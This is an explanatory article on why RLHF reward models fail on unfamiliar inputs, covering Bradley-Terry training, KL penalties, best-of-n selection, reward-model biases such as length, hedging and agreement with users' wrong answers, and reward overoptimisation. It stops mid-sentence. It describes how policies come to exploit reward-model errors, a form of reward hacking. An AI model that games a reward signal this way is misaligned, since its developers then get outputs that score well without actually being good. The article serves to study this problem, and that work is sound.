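# Why reward models fail on inputs unlike their training preference pairs

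## What a reward model learns from and what it is used for

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single score that predicts how much people would like the response. Developers build reward models because human judgment is slow and expensive. Raters compare a limited number of responses, the network learns to predict their choices, and developers then use its scores in place of the raters' judgments to train a language model or choose among its outputs. Training a language model this way is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. OpenAI used it to train models to summarize text in 2020 and to follow general instructions in 2022, and it has since become a common way to turn a text predictor into an assistant.

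A reward model works best as a substitute for human raters on responses that resemble the ones they compared. Training a language model to score highly tends to produce responses unlike those. This causes trouble partly because the reward model receives so little information during its own training.

### From a label to a score

*Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020) trained models to summarise Reddit posts. In one post, a man of 20 asks for tips before his first ever date, a bicycle trip to the beach. One candidate summary mentions a date with a girl he met a few days ago and asks what to bring. Another mentions that this is his first date, that they will cycle, and that he is nervous. A rater reads the post and both summaries and picks the better one. If the rater picks the second summary, the training data gain one preference pair, made up of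 the post, the chosen summary and the rejected summary. The pair doesn't record why the rater chose that summary or how strongly the rater preferred it.

The reward model itself starts as a pretrained language model. Its builders replace the final layer, which would predict the next word, with a layer that outputs one number. To connect such numbers to choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. As Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) sets it out, each item has a hidden positive strength, and the observed choices are a noisy reflection of these strengths. If the strength of a response is e raised to its score r, the probability that a rater prefers response A to response B is

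P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

Suppose the model scores the summary with the nerves 2.0 and the other 0.5. The difference is 1.5, which the formula converts to a probability of about 0.82 that the rater chooses the first. The training loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the rater's actual choice, here about 0.20. If the rater had chosen the other summary, the loss would have been about 1.70. Training adjusts the network's weights to reduce the average loss over all pairs, which tends to raise the scores of chosen responses and lower those of rejected ones. Each pair's effect on the scores is proportional to the probability that the model gave to the choice the rater didn't make (0.18 in the example), so pairs that the model already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little further effect.

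The loss depends only on the difference between the two scores, so scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would have given the same loss. Zhao (2026) proves in *From Approximation to Emergence* that adding any constant to all the scores for one prompt leaves every predicted preference unchanged. A score of 2.0 therefore does not mean that a summary is good. The rater would have chosen one of the two summaries even if both were poor. Stiennon and colleagues set the zero point by convention, shifting the scores so that human-written reference summaries averaged zero. The pair also does not show whether the rater preferred the chosen summary for its content or merely for its length.

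### Uses of the score

In reinforcement learning, the language model under training, called the policy, writes a response to a prompt and the reward model scores it. An algorithm, often proximal policy optimisation (PPO), then changes the policy's weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Developers usually subtract a penalty from the score:

R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

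Here x is the prompt, y the response, π the current policy and π₀ the model from which training started. The logarithm, averaged over the policy's responses, is the KL divergence, which measures how far the policy has moved from π₀. The coefficient β sets the strength of the penalty for moving. Stiennon and colleagues used the penalty to discourage the policy from collapsing onto a single kind of output and to keep its outputs close to those on which the reward model was trained.

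How much protection this gives depends on β. Zhao derives the exact policy that maximises the penalised objective. This policy multiplies the starting probability of each response by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to sum to one. The gap of 1.5 between the two Reddit summaries therefore multiplies the odds in favour of the higher-scoring one by about 4.5 when β is 1, and by more than three million when β is 0.1. PPO only approximates this optimum, but under a weak penalty, a response that the reward model overrates by a single point can still become much more likely than better ones.

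In best-of-n sampling, the developer draws n responses to the same prompt, scores them all and keeps the one with the highest score. The policy's weights do not change. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, computed the resulting KL divergence with the formula log n − (n − 1)/n. Sixteen samples give about 1.8, a thousand about 5.9, and the 60,000 used in their largest run about 10. Each further unit of divergence requires nearly three times as many samples, so best-of-n is an inefficient way to move far from the starting model.

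Developers can also use the score to filter data. *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) describes rejection sampling, in which developers draw several responses to each prompt, rank them with a reward model and train further on the best. Any systematic error in the ranking then becomes part of the dataset, where it may remain after the reward model is no longer used.

### Scalar scores and written judgments

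Another way to automate the rater is to have a language model evaluate responses. *RRC* (2026) distinguishes discriminative reward models, which map the network's last internal representation of prompt and response to a number, from generative ones, which produce their judgment as text. According to the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), the most common generative form is the "LLM-as-a-judge", a language model instructed to evaluate a response. A program then extracts the score from the model's text. Such a judge may never have been trained on preference pairs, though some developers train it further for the task.

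The two designs have different strengths. Malik and colleagues tested both on prompts with one correct response and three incorrect ones. The best scalar model, with 8 billion parameters, averaged 84.1% over six domains, against 79.5% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro as a judge. Gemini scored much higher on mathematics (89.8% against 77.6%) but much lower at telling on-topic answers from answers to a slightly different question (80.5% against 98.4%). Another survey, *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), reports that generative models also generalise better to unfamiliar datasets. However, a judge has to write before it scores, so each score takes more computation. The main experiments on over-optimisation use scalar models.

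### Held-out pair accuracy

The usual test of a reward model is its held-out pair accuracy, the share of preference pairs kept out of training for which it scores the chosen response higher. Guessing yields 50%, and nobody should expect 100% because raters disagree with one another. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang et al., 2022), which introduced OpenAI's InstructGPT, reports that its raters agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. Its reward models were 72.4% accurate at predicting the preferences of raters whose labels they had trained on.

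The simplest way to get test pairs is to set some aside at random. Gao and colleagues, for example, generated 100,000 comparisons and reserved a tenth. The reserved pairs are new to the model, but they come from the same collection of prompts, response-writing models and raters as the rest. Ouyang and colleagues asked each rater to rank four to nine responses to a prompt, which yields 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. If a developer shuffles these pairs before splitting them, the same response can even appear in both the training and test sets.

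Ouyang and colleagues were more careful, dividing their prompts by customer so that no customer's prompts appeared in both training and test data. In a separate experiment, they divided their raters into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. Accuracy fell from 72.4% to 69.6%. This small drop suggests the models had learned more than particular raters' habits. But the raters all worked for the same project under the same instructions, and most of the responses they compared came from the same family of models. Ziegler and colleagues (2019), in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, had already called it "perilous" to evaluate a model with the same pool of raters that labelled its training data. A model that does well on such a test has fitted those raters' judgments, but the judgments may not capture what the developers care about.

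### Three kinds of unfamiliar input

Distribution shift is a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it is used on. Zhao writes the error in use as the error on the training distribution plus a term for the change in distribution. Held-out data from a random split estimates only the first term. The second may arise because the inputs change while the rule linking them to labels stays the same (covariate shift), or because the rule itself changes (concept shift). For a reward model, new topics would be an example of covariate shift, and raters with different values would be an example of concept shift.

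Unfamiliar inputs reach a reward model by three routes, and evidence about one route does not settle the others.

A reward model encounters ordinary inputs of a new sort when users ask about new subjects or a developer applies it to a new task. Its results on these inputs can be good or poor. Stiennon and colleagues tested their Reddit-trained reward models on summaries of news articles, and the larger model agreed with raters 66.5% of the time, almost as often as the raters agreed with each other (66.9%). *When In-Distribution Gains Fail* (2026) reports that strong models trained on preference labels from weaker models appeared successful on data like their training data but failed to transfer to other preference datasets.

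**Responses that the policy drifts into.** Even when the prompts stay the same, training moves the policy's responses away from those the raters compared. *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) shows that the reward model can remain inaccurate on the new responses even with unlimited preference pairs from the original policy. Unless the network can represent human preferences exactly, the best fit for the original policy's responses is generally not the best fit for a later policy's. In the theoretical analysis in *Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026), more relevant pairs can improve the fit on the training distribution, while pairs closer to the policy's own outputs can reduce the mismatch between that distribution and those outputs.

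**Inputs found by deliberate search.** A person or a program holds the reward model fixed and alters a poor response until its score is high. Reinforcement learning also optimizes for high scores, so this case is not sharply separate from drift. But reinforcement learning uses responses sampled from the policy, usually under a KL penalty, while an attacker can use text that no language model would plausibly produce. An attacker also needs only one success, so average accuracy is the wrong measure. Zhao defines the worst-case alternative as the largest error over a specified set of test distributions, and notes that the set must be limited, because an unlimited one would include distributions with arbitrary labels and make low worst-case error impossible. A claim of robustness to search is therefore of little use without a description of the searches it covers.

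For policy drift there is a standard definition of what goes wrong. The reward-model generalisation gap, in Zhao's formulation, is the mismatch between the quality of preference prediction on the distribution that generated the training pairs and its quality on the outputs of the optimised policy. Expressed as a difference in average loss:

gap = (loss on pairs from the optimised policy) − (loss on pairs from the training distribution)

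The gap depends on both the reward model and the policy, so it can grow as the policy trains even though the reward model has not changed. Measuring it requires new labels on the updated policy's outputs. Stiennon and colleagues collected such labels and found that their reward models agreed with raters 62% of the time on pairs of summaries from optimised policies, which is better than chance. Lower agreement on such pairs may come partly from the pairs being harder to judge, for people as well as reward models, because two summaries from the same well-trained policy may differ little.

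### Why experiments replace people with a gold reward model

Gao and colleagues explain that this is hard to study with people because accurate estimates of preference require many new labels, the effects of interest are often small, and a curve requires measurements at many points. They therefore used a large "gold" reward model, with 6 billion parameters, in place of human raters. They used it to label pairs of responses from the policy, then trained smaller "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on those labels. Next, they optimised the policy against a proxy and scored the results with the gold model, treating its scores as the true reward. Because the gold model can score any response at any stage, they could see exactly where the two scores diverged.

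Researchers still use this design, now at a larger scale. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion. They trained the proxies on up to 300,000 pairs and evaluated them on 128 prompts absent from the training data, with 8,192 responses to each. The total was more than a million responses, far more than a research group could ask people to read.

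However, the experiment measures agreement between two networks. Gao and colleagues point out that it cannot capture the mismatch between labels and what people want, as when raters choose a response that only appears to meet their intention. They also warn that reward models resemble one another. If the gold model and the proxy both overrate long answers, a policy that learns to pad its answers will appear to improve on both scores, and the experiment will understate the damage. The gold model must also extrapolate on text sufficiently unlike its own training data, where its score could be too high or too low.

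Labels from a gold model are also more consistent than those from people, because in the basic design the response with the higher gold score always wins. Aouad and colleagues repeated part of their work with labels drawn at random from the Bradley-Terry probabilities, which reversed 33.6% of them, and found similar trends with a slightly looser fit. This imitates inconsistent raters, but not groups of raters who consistently want different things, because every label is still based on a single gold score.

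Stiennon and colleagues asked human raters to judge policies optimised to different degrees against an early reward model. The raters' preference for the policies also rose at first and then fell as optimisation increased, so the basic pattern is not an artefact of using gold models in place of people. It is less certain whether the sizes of the effects measured with gold models carry over to people, and Aouad and colleagues leave testing their own results against human preferences to future work.

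## What the training pairs leave undetermined

A gold reward model can label any number of pairs consistently, but no number of pairs determines every score. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) point out in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* that several reward functions often fit the same data equally well, even when the data are unlimited. Some differences between these functions are harmless, but others matter a good deal because the network still has to score unfamiliar responses, and those scores depend partly on its pretraining, its design and chance.

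### Missing comparisons

The arbitrary constant added to the scores can differ from prompt to prompt. So if a reward model scores two answers to a cooking question 4 and 3, and two answers to a legal question 1 and 0, the cooking answers are not necessarily better. This doesn't matter when a developer picks the best of several responses to one prompt. It also doesn't change the optimal policy under a KL penalty, because adding the constant multiplies the weight of every response to the prompt by the same factor.

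The constants do cause trouble when developers combine several reward models. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, note that the median or minimum of several models' scores is meaningless if the models have different constants. They therefore added a small term to the training loss that pulls the two scores in each pair towards a sum of zero.

A more serious gap occurs when raters never compare one group of responses to a prompt with the rest. For example, they might compare refusals with other refusals and full answers with other full answers, but never a refusal with a full answer. Raising the score of every refusal by 10 would then leave the loss unchanged, so the pairs provide no information about whether the best refusal is better than the worst answer. The extreme case is a kind of response that appears in no pair, because its score does not affect the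 loss at all.

Preference pairs also reveal little about how much raters disagree over a single response. *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance* (2026) studies a reward model that predicts an average score and a standard deviation for each response, and proves that preference pairs alone cannot determine these values. For instance, doubling every average and every standard deviation leaves all the predicted preferences unchanged. The paper proposes adding labels on single responses, and proves that labels relative to two different quality thresholds are enough to determine both quantities.

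A neural network gives every response a score, and because all its scores depend on the same weights, training on one pair shifts the scores of other responses. *Compression Precedes, Content Decides* (2026) describes reward models trained on 1,000 pairs in which the chosen response gave harmful advice in fields such as medicine, finance and home safety. These models also scored harmful responses higher on open-ended questions unrelated to the advice, while a control trained on benign pairs did not. The harmful pairs were consistent with both a narrow rule about advice and a general preference for harm, and the models learned something closer to the general preference.

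### A toy case with accuracy and length

Suppose that in every training pair the chosen answer is correct and long, and the rejected answer is incorrect and short. Let a be 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one, let l be 1 for a long answer and 0 for a short one, and let the reward model compute

r = w₁a + w₂l

The score difference in every training pair is w₁ + w₂. The loss depends only on this sum, so any two weights that add up to 3 give the same loss (about 0.05 per pair). But different choices of these weights can rank a short correct answer and a long incorrect one differently, because the score difference there is w₁ − w₂.

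| Rule | w₁ (accuracy) | w₂ (length) | Difference in a training pair | Short correct minus long incorrect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy only | 3 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Length only | 0 | 3 | 3 | −3 |
| Equal mix | 1.5 | 1.5 | 3 | 0 |

Held-out pairs from the same collection cannot distinguish the three rules, since all three get every pair right, and collecting more pairs of the same kind does not help either. Only pairs in which the more accurate answer is not the longer one can distinguish them. If one pair in ten had a short correct answer and a long incorrect one, and the rater chose the correct one, the average loss of the length-only rule would rise to about 0.35, while that of the accuracy rule would stay at 0.05.

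Without such pairs, the training procedure determines the mix of weights. Gradient descent from zero weights increases each weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so features of equal size produce the equal mix. But suppose the network represents length twice as strongly, so that l is 2 for a long answer. The length weight then grows twice as fast, and each unit of that weight adds twice as much to the score. When the score difference within a training pair reaches 3, length contributes 2.4 and accuracy only 0.6. The model would assign the short correct answer a 14% probability of beating the long incorrect one, despite having made no errors in training. Length is much easier to detect than correctness, so a real network may well rely more on length too.

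Experiments outside language have produced similar failures. *Causal Confusion and Reward Misidentification in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (2022) reports three benchmark tasks on which policies behaved poorly when optimised for learned rewards with high test accuracy, even when those rewards were trained on large amounts of preference data. The factors it examines include distractor features that do not causally affect the preference.

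### Equal test accuracy, different scores

Researchers call a training procedure underspecified if it reliably produces models that do well on held-out data from the training distribution but differ from one another on other data. To test whether this is true of reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues pretrained Google's T5 language model from scratch five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. They then fine-tuned each pretrained model five times on the same preference data, again with different seeds, to get 25 reward models per task and size.

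The 25 models had nearly the same accuracy on held-out pairs. At the largest size, it averaged 71.4% for summaries of Reddit posts (standard deviation 0.8 points) and 69.2% for helpful dialogue (standard deviation 0.6 points). But when the researchers had the models pick the best of 16 new responses, two models with different pretraining seeds picked different responses more than half the time, on both tasks and at every size.

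Some of those disagreements could be over responses of almost equal quality. But models with a different pretraining seed also scored a model's top picks significantly lower than models with the same seed did. This suggests that each model overrated its own picks and that models with the same pretraining shared some of these errors. The gap did not disappear in larger models.

Reward models can differ even when they share the same pretraining. In *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025), ten reward models shared one frozen language model and differed only in their output layers, which were trained separately on the same data. Their scores for the same responses still varied widely on RewardBench, a public collection of test pairs, and constant offsets did not explain all of the variation. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) reports a milder result from five training seeds. Overall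 scores on the newer RewardBench 2 varied by only about 0.011, but scores on a part of the benchmark that tests subtle differences varied by 0.072.

The choice of base model has a more systematic effect. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026) compares reward models built on Meta's Llama with others built on Google's Gemma by scoring every token in the vocabulary as a response to a prompt and examining the highest and lowest scorers. The two families ranked value-laden words differently, and the differences matched those in the base models' own probabilities. They persisted when the researchers trained new reward models with the source and quantity of preference data held constant. So where the preference pairs don't settle a question of values, the reward model's answer comes partly from the base model's pretraining text.

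### What reward models memorise

Real preference data are less tidy than the toy case, and some pairs contradict any given shortcut. A large network can fit these exceptions one by one without giving up the shortcut elsewhere. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, looked for this using a measure called counterfactual memorisation, which they computed for each preference pair:

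counterfactual memorisation = (average probability of the rater's choice, under models trained on the pair) − (the same average, under models not trained on it)

If the first average is 0.9 and the second is 0.4, the pair's value is 0.5, and the models get the pair right only when they have seen it. A low value could mean that the models do well or badly whether or not they have seen the pair, so the researchers also analysed the two averages separately.

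They trained the same reward model on 25 subsets of each dataset, with each pair in 20 of the subsets. They split the data by user, so no model was tested on users whose choices it had trained on. The first dataset, PRISM, has about 57,900 pairs from some 1,400 users in 38 countries, who rated responses from 1 to 100. The responses to the first prompt of each conversation came from a pool of 21 language models. The second dataset is Community, and they used its English portion, which has about 137,000 pairs from some 770 users in India and the United States. These users picked the best of four responses, all from the same Llama model.

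To find out what the memorised pairs had in common, Verhoeven and colleagues labelled the responses with 84 features, such as length, politeness and refusal, and added the datasets' records about users and models. They then trained a small neural network to predict each pair's memorisation value from the differences between its two responses. The network explained 39% of the variance on PRISM and 33% on Community. They used SHAP, a standard attribution method, to calculate how much each feature contributed to its predictions.

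The strength of the users' preference was one of the best predictors of memorisation in both datasets. Reward models did better on training pairs with a clear winner, but a clear winner helped much less on held-out pairs. Ideally, a model would use general rules for the obvious cases and memorise only the difficult ones. Verhoeven and colleagues suggest that the Bradley-Terry loss encourages the reverse, because a model can safely lower it by widening the score gap on clear-cut pairs, but they leave a proper test to future work. Their training loss for PRISM also included the size of the users' preference, which could have contributed to the pattern. However, the Community models showed the same pattern without that information, so the modified loss cannot be the whole explanation.

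The strongest predictor on PRISM was which model wrote the response. The reward models had learned the styles of the 21 language models and favoured some over others. When a usually popular model's response lost, the reward models' performance fell moderately on training pairs and substantially on held-out ones. The preference had some basis, because the reward models' ranking of the 21 closely matched the users' ranking (rank correlations of 0.81 to 0.85). But it is little help in judging a response from a model outside the 21, and relying on it still improves scores on a held-out set with responses from the same 21 models.

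**How users were recruited.** All the Community responses came from one model, and in that data differences between users mattered more. Performance on held-out pairs dropped sharply for users with at most a secondary education. These users did not differ from the rest in English proficiency or choice of topics, but almost all had joined in a second recruitment wave that aimed to include more people with less education. Verhoeven and colleagues interpret the drop as a sign that the reward model memorised an artefact of data collection. The evidence for this is weaker than for model identity, because education and recruitment wave coincide so closely that the data cannot rule out a real difference in what these users prefer.

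On unseen pairs, the reward models tended to favour responses that were longer, more complex and compliant with the request. They had to memorise the pairs in which a user preferred a shorter response or a refusal. A separate analysis, which extracted features from the language model's internal representations, found that the most memorised PRISM pairs tended to have brief chosen responses, sometimes of a single word. Much as in the toy case, the models fitted the counterexamples in the training data but, among new responses, still favoured longer ones.

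The main reward model was a small one, Llama-3.2-1B, and training adjusted about 2% as many parameters as a full fine-tune would. The researchers deliberately trained it for longer than needed so that memorisation would be visible, which left its accuracy slightly below its best, at 63% on PRISM and 69% on Community. They repeated a smaller version of the experiment on a 3-billion-parameter model. Its memorisation values were slightly higher but correlated strongly with those of the smaller model, and the same features predicted them. That is some reassurance, but the researchers caution against drawing conclusions about models above 10 billion parameters. Their analysis also identifies associations, not causes.

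### Biases in stronger reward models

Larger models trained on more carefully chosen pairs have shortcuts too. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) audited five reward models. Three came from the Skywork-Reward-V2 series, including the 8-billion-parameter Llama version that led the RewardBench 2 ranking at the time, and a fourth came from the Allen Institute for AI. The fifth, a much weaker DeBERTa model from 2023 that serves as a point of comparison, scored 26.4% on RewardBench 2, where guessing yields about 25%.

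To test the effect of length, they used school mathematics problems, because a solution can be made longer and stay correct. Each reward model compared an incorrect solution, averaging about 184 words, first with a correct one averaging about 171 words and then with a padded version of the correct one averaging about 477 words. To test the effect of hedging, they put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" before a correct answer and measured how much less often it beat an incorrect one. To test the effect of agreeing with the user, they took questions the reward model had got right, added a wrong suggestion from the user, and counted how often the model then scored the wrong answer higher.

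| Reward model | Normal correct solution beats incorrect | Padded correct solution beats incorrect | Accuracy lost to hedging (points) | Prefers the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 9.4 | 63.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 30.6 | 43.1% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 23.1 | 23.7% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 22.6 | 58.3% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 27.1 | 30.8% |

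DeBERTa shows the familiar bias towards length. It could not tell correct solutions from incorrect ones at normal lengths, but it usually chose the correct solution when that solution was padded. The four newer models have the opposite bias and often reject correct solutions for being long. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and Fein and colleagues attribute the reversal to this. In the toy case, this corresponds to new pairs making the length weight negative.

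The bias against hedging is even stronger when both answers are wrong. On multiple-choice mathematics, Skywork-Llama-8B scored a hedged wrong answer above a confident wrong answer only 0.7% of the time. Training on such scores would reward a policy for sounding certain regardless of how likely its answer was to be correct. All five models' scores also depended on where the correct option appeared in a list.

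Fein and colleagues also found traces of the model-identity effect. They measured how typical each of 4,800 responses was of each of ten language models, relative to the others, and correlated this with the reward. The average correlation was only about 0.1 in absolute value, but every reward model had correlations of 0.2 to 0.4 in absolute value with particular language models. By a rough calculation, 4% to 16% of the variation in reward ranks is therefore associated with a single model's style. This fits the memorisation study's findings on PRISM, though Fein and colleagues worked at a larger scale and used a different method.

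Their proposed fix does not require retraining. To correct for length, for example, they average the reward model's internal representations of padded correct solutions, subtract the average for normal ones, and treat the result as a "length" direction. They then remove the component along this direction from every representation before the final layer computes the score. This raised AllenAI-Llama-8B's accuracy on padded solutions from 56.2% to 75.5%, with no loss on normal ones. A similar correction reduced the average hedging penalty from 22.6 points to roughly zero. Average accuracy on RewardBench 2 changed little. It was 70.1% before either correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the hedging correction.

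The method failed on agreement with the user. After correction, AllenAI-Llama-8B preferred the user's suggestion on multiple-choice mathematics 27.6% of the time when it was right, down from 96.3%, and 88.7% of the time when it was wrong, up from 75.6%. Agreement is often a sign of a good answer, so removing everything associated with it also removes useful information. Even a successful correction for one feature can make a model rely on another instead.

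In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) examined four reward models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, all trained on the public Skywork collection of preference pairs. They had a language model rewrite responses to exaggerate one of five features (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery of the user or vagueness) while keeping the rest as similar as possible. For each feature, they collected 100 pairs of responses with and without the exaggeration. Three people judged each pair, and the majority view served as the standard.

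The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. For jargon and vagueness, they disagreed more than 50% of the time, which is worse than chance. They preferred the version with a list 89.5% of the time but disagreed with people on only about 15% of these pairs, because people liked the lists too. A strong preference for a surface feature is therefore not always an error. Language models acting as judges preferred the flattering version about 75% to 85% of the time, while people preferred it about half the time.

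In a sample of 2,500 training pairs, raters chose the response with a list 65.5% of the time when only one response had one, and the response with jargon 54.4% of the time when only one used it. The reward models preferred jargon more strongly than the raters did. Across the five features, a feature's presence had an average correlation of −0.12 with human choices on the rewritten pairs and +0.36 with the reward models' choices. The models had apparently exaggerated modest patterns in the training data.

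Bharadwaj and colleagues also changed the training pairs, which tests whether the pairs were responsible more directly than correlations can. They rewrote rejected responses that lacked a feature to include it, then fine-tuned the reward models on pairs in which the original chosen response was preferred to the rewritten one. The models' average disagreement with people fell from 39.4% to 32.5%, with the largest improvements for vagueness (22.8 points) and jargon (17.1). Disagreement rose from 12.6% to 17.3% for lists and from 40.6% to 44.4% for flattery, because the models had not been overrating these features and now underrated them. With only 100 short English queries per feature, changes of a few points are uncertain. The larger changes are good evidence that training on pairs that separate a feature from quality can weaken a shortcut, and that penalising a feature in every pair can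 create a new one.

### Scores from token probabilities

The same pairs can also produce different reward models depending on how the network turns its internal representation into a score. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs without building a separate reward model first. The trained language model π still defines a score for every response, based on the same log-ratio as the KL penalty:

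r(x, y) = β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)]

Researchers call this an implicit reward model, and they call the usual design, which has a separate output layer, an explicit reward model. Implicit reward models have a poor record on unfamiliar data. *HAF-RM* (2024) reports accuracies close to 50% on nearly all its tests outside the training distribution, and *On the Limited Generalization Capability of the Implicit Reward Model* (2024) studies this weakness.

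Razin, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?*, set out to explain it. They first analysed what a single training step on one pair does to the score of some other response, assuming that the internal representations stay fixed. For an explicit model, the change is proportional to

h · (h⁺ − h⁻)

where h represents the other response together with its prompt, and h⁺ and h⁻ represent the chosen and rejected responses with theirs. Only the representations matter. If "Certainly" and "Yes" have similar representations, training the model to prefer "Yes" to "No" will also tend to raise the score of "Certainly".

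For an implicit model, the change also depends on which tokens the responses contain. Shared tokens push the scores of two similar responses in the same direction. Different tokens in the same position can push the scores apart, because next-token probabilities must sum to one, so making "Yes" more likely can make "Certainly" less likely. Training can therefore lower the score of a response that means the same as the chosen one.

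Suppose every response is a single token. The implicit model's loss for a pair then depends on the difference between two log-probabilities, and the normalising term, which involves the rest of the vocabulary, cancels out. Training changes the output weights only for tokens that appear in the pairs. Two tokens that never appear keep their original relative probabilities, so their implicit scores remain tied. Razin and colleagues prove that the implicit model's accuracy on pairs of such tokens is exactly 50%, however long it trains, even though it fits the training pairs perfectly. The explicit model can do much better, because it eventually ranks correctly every new pair that the widest-margin separator of the training representations ranks correctly.

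The researchers then dropped these assumptions and trained complete models. In a controlled test, they wrote four responses agreeing with a statement and four disagreeing, and trained the models to prefer agreement. Both kinds of reward model scored 100% on the original wordings. On paraphrases, the explicit models still scored 100%, but the implicit ones scored about 2%, far below the 50% expected from guessing. Training had therefore led the implicit models to prefer disagreement when the responses were paraphrased.

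They also trained both kinds on two real datasets, UltraFeedback (general chat) and RewardMATH (mathematics), starting from six language models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. For the chat-trained models, the reworded responses were paraphrases and translations into French and Spanish.

| Training data | Test data | Explicit | Implicit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | Held-out chat | 75.2% | 64.6% |
| Chat | Reworded or translated chat | 66.5% | 60.2% |
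| Chat | Mathematics and code | 62.1% | 72.0% |
| Mathematics | Held-out mathematics | 97.1% | 97.2% |
| Mathematics | Mathematics in another form | 98.8% | 51.5% |
| Mathematics | Chat and code | 50.5% | 51.7% |

Razin and colleagues also tested a rival explanation, that an implicit model has a harder task because it must learn to produce good responses as well as recognise them. They trained both kinds of model to recognise Hamiltonian cycles, routes that visit every point of a graph once and return to the start, which are easy to check but hard to find. The implicit models classified 99.3% of unseen cases correctly, slightly more than the explicit models did. They could not generate a single valid cycle, so recognition evidently did not depend on generation.

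A separate output layer gives an advantage only when the wording changes. Even then, explicit models trained on chat lost almost nine points on reworded chat. They also did worse than implicit models on mathematics and code, a result that Razin and colleagues do not explain. After training on mathematics alone, neither kind did much better than chance on chat and code.

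## How optimisation finds the reward model's errors

Optimisation makes the policy produce more of the responses that the reward model scores highly, including those it scores highly by mistake. An error too rare to affect accuracy on held-out pairs can therefore come to affect most of what the policy produces. The reward model's errors would do limited damage if the policy kept producing the same mix of responses.

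### One bad response in a thousand

Suppose that 1 in 1,000 of the starting model's responses to a prompt is worse than all the others, but the reward model scores it highest and ranks the rest perfectly. If a tester draws pairs at random from the starting model, about 0.2% of them will contain such a response, so the mistake lowers pair accuracy by at most about 0.2 percentage points, or two pairs in a test of 1,000.

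Best-of-n sampling, however, picks a bad response whenever the n draws include at least one, which happens with probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. The table compares this risk with the win rate. The win rate is the probability that the selected response is truly better than a new one drawn from the starting model, with ties counted as half.

| Samples (n) | KL divergence | Chance of picking a bad response | Win rate |
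|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1% | 50% |
| 16 | 1.8 | 1.6% | 92.6% |
| 31 | 2.5 | 3.1% | 93.9% |
| 256 | 4.5 | 22.6% | 77.1% |
| 1,000 | 5.9 | 63.2% | 36.8% |

At first, extra samples improve the best ordinary response a lot and add little risk. The win rate peaks at about 31 samples and drops below 50% just before 700. Beyond that point, a response drawn at random is more likely to be better than the selected one. The average reward-model score rises throughout, because another sample can raise the highest score in the batch but never lower it.

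The same reasoning applies to any set of responses. If the starting model produces a member of the set with probability p, the chance that n draws include one is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which is never more than np. Best-of-n therefore raises the probability of any set by a factor of at most n, so the reward model's average error on the selected responses is at most n times its average error on the starting model's responses. If quality runs from 0 to 1 and the average error on the starting model's responses is 0.001, the limit with 16 samples is 0.016. With 1,000 samples the limit is 1, the full width of the scale, so it offers no protection.

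### From average error to regret

Policy regret is the gold reward lost by optimising the reward model in place of the gold reward itself. More generally, researchers measure it against a comparator, some good policy that the developer would like to match. Sriraman and Block (2026), in *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment*, bound the regret of best-of-n in terms of win rate. Let ε be the pair error, the average disagreement between the reward model and the gold reward on two random responses from the starting model. Leaving out constants and logarithmic factors, the bound is

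regret ≤ nε + (the comparator's probability in excess of n times the starting model's)

The first term is the harm from selecting for errors. The second accounts for good responses that the starting model produces too rarely to appear among n samples. More samples increase the first term and reduce the second, so an intermediate n is best.

Sriraman and Block also prove that no other method that samples and scores responses can do much better in the worst case. In their proof, the reward model makes the opposite mistake from the one in the example. It gives no extra reward to a rare set of excellent responses. A comparator that favours these responses does well, but the scores can't be used to find them.

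Win rate counts a bad response as one loss, however bad it is. Suppose the ordinary responses in the example differ by at most 1 unit of gold reward, and a bad one is 100 units worse than any of them. Best-of-16 still has a win rate of 92.6%, but its additional bad responses lower its average gold reward by about 1.5 units, while better choices among ordinary responses can raise it by at most 1. Its average reward is therefore lower than the starting model's, even though pair accuracy is the same as before. Sriraman and Block show that a small pair error does not guarantee a small loss of expected reward.

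For expected reward, the relevant analysis is by Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*. They measure the reward model's error by ε², now the average squared difference between its score and the gold reward on the starting model's responses. They measure how far a policy π is from the starting model π₀ by a coverage coefficient:

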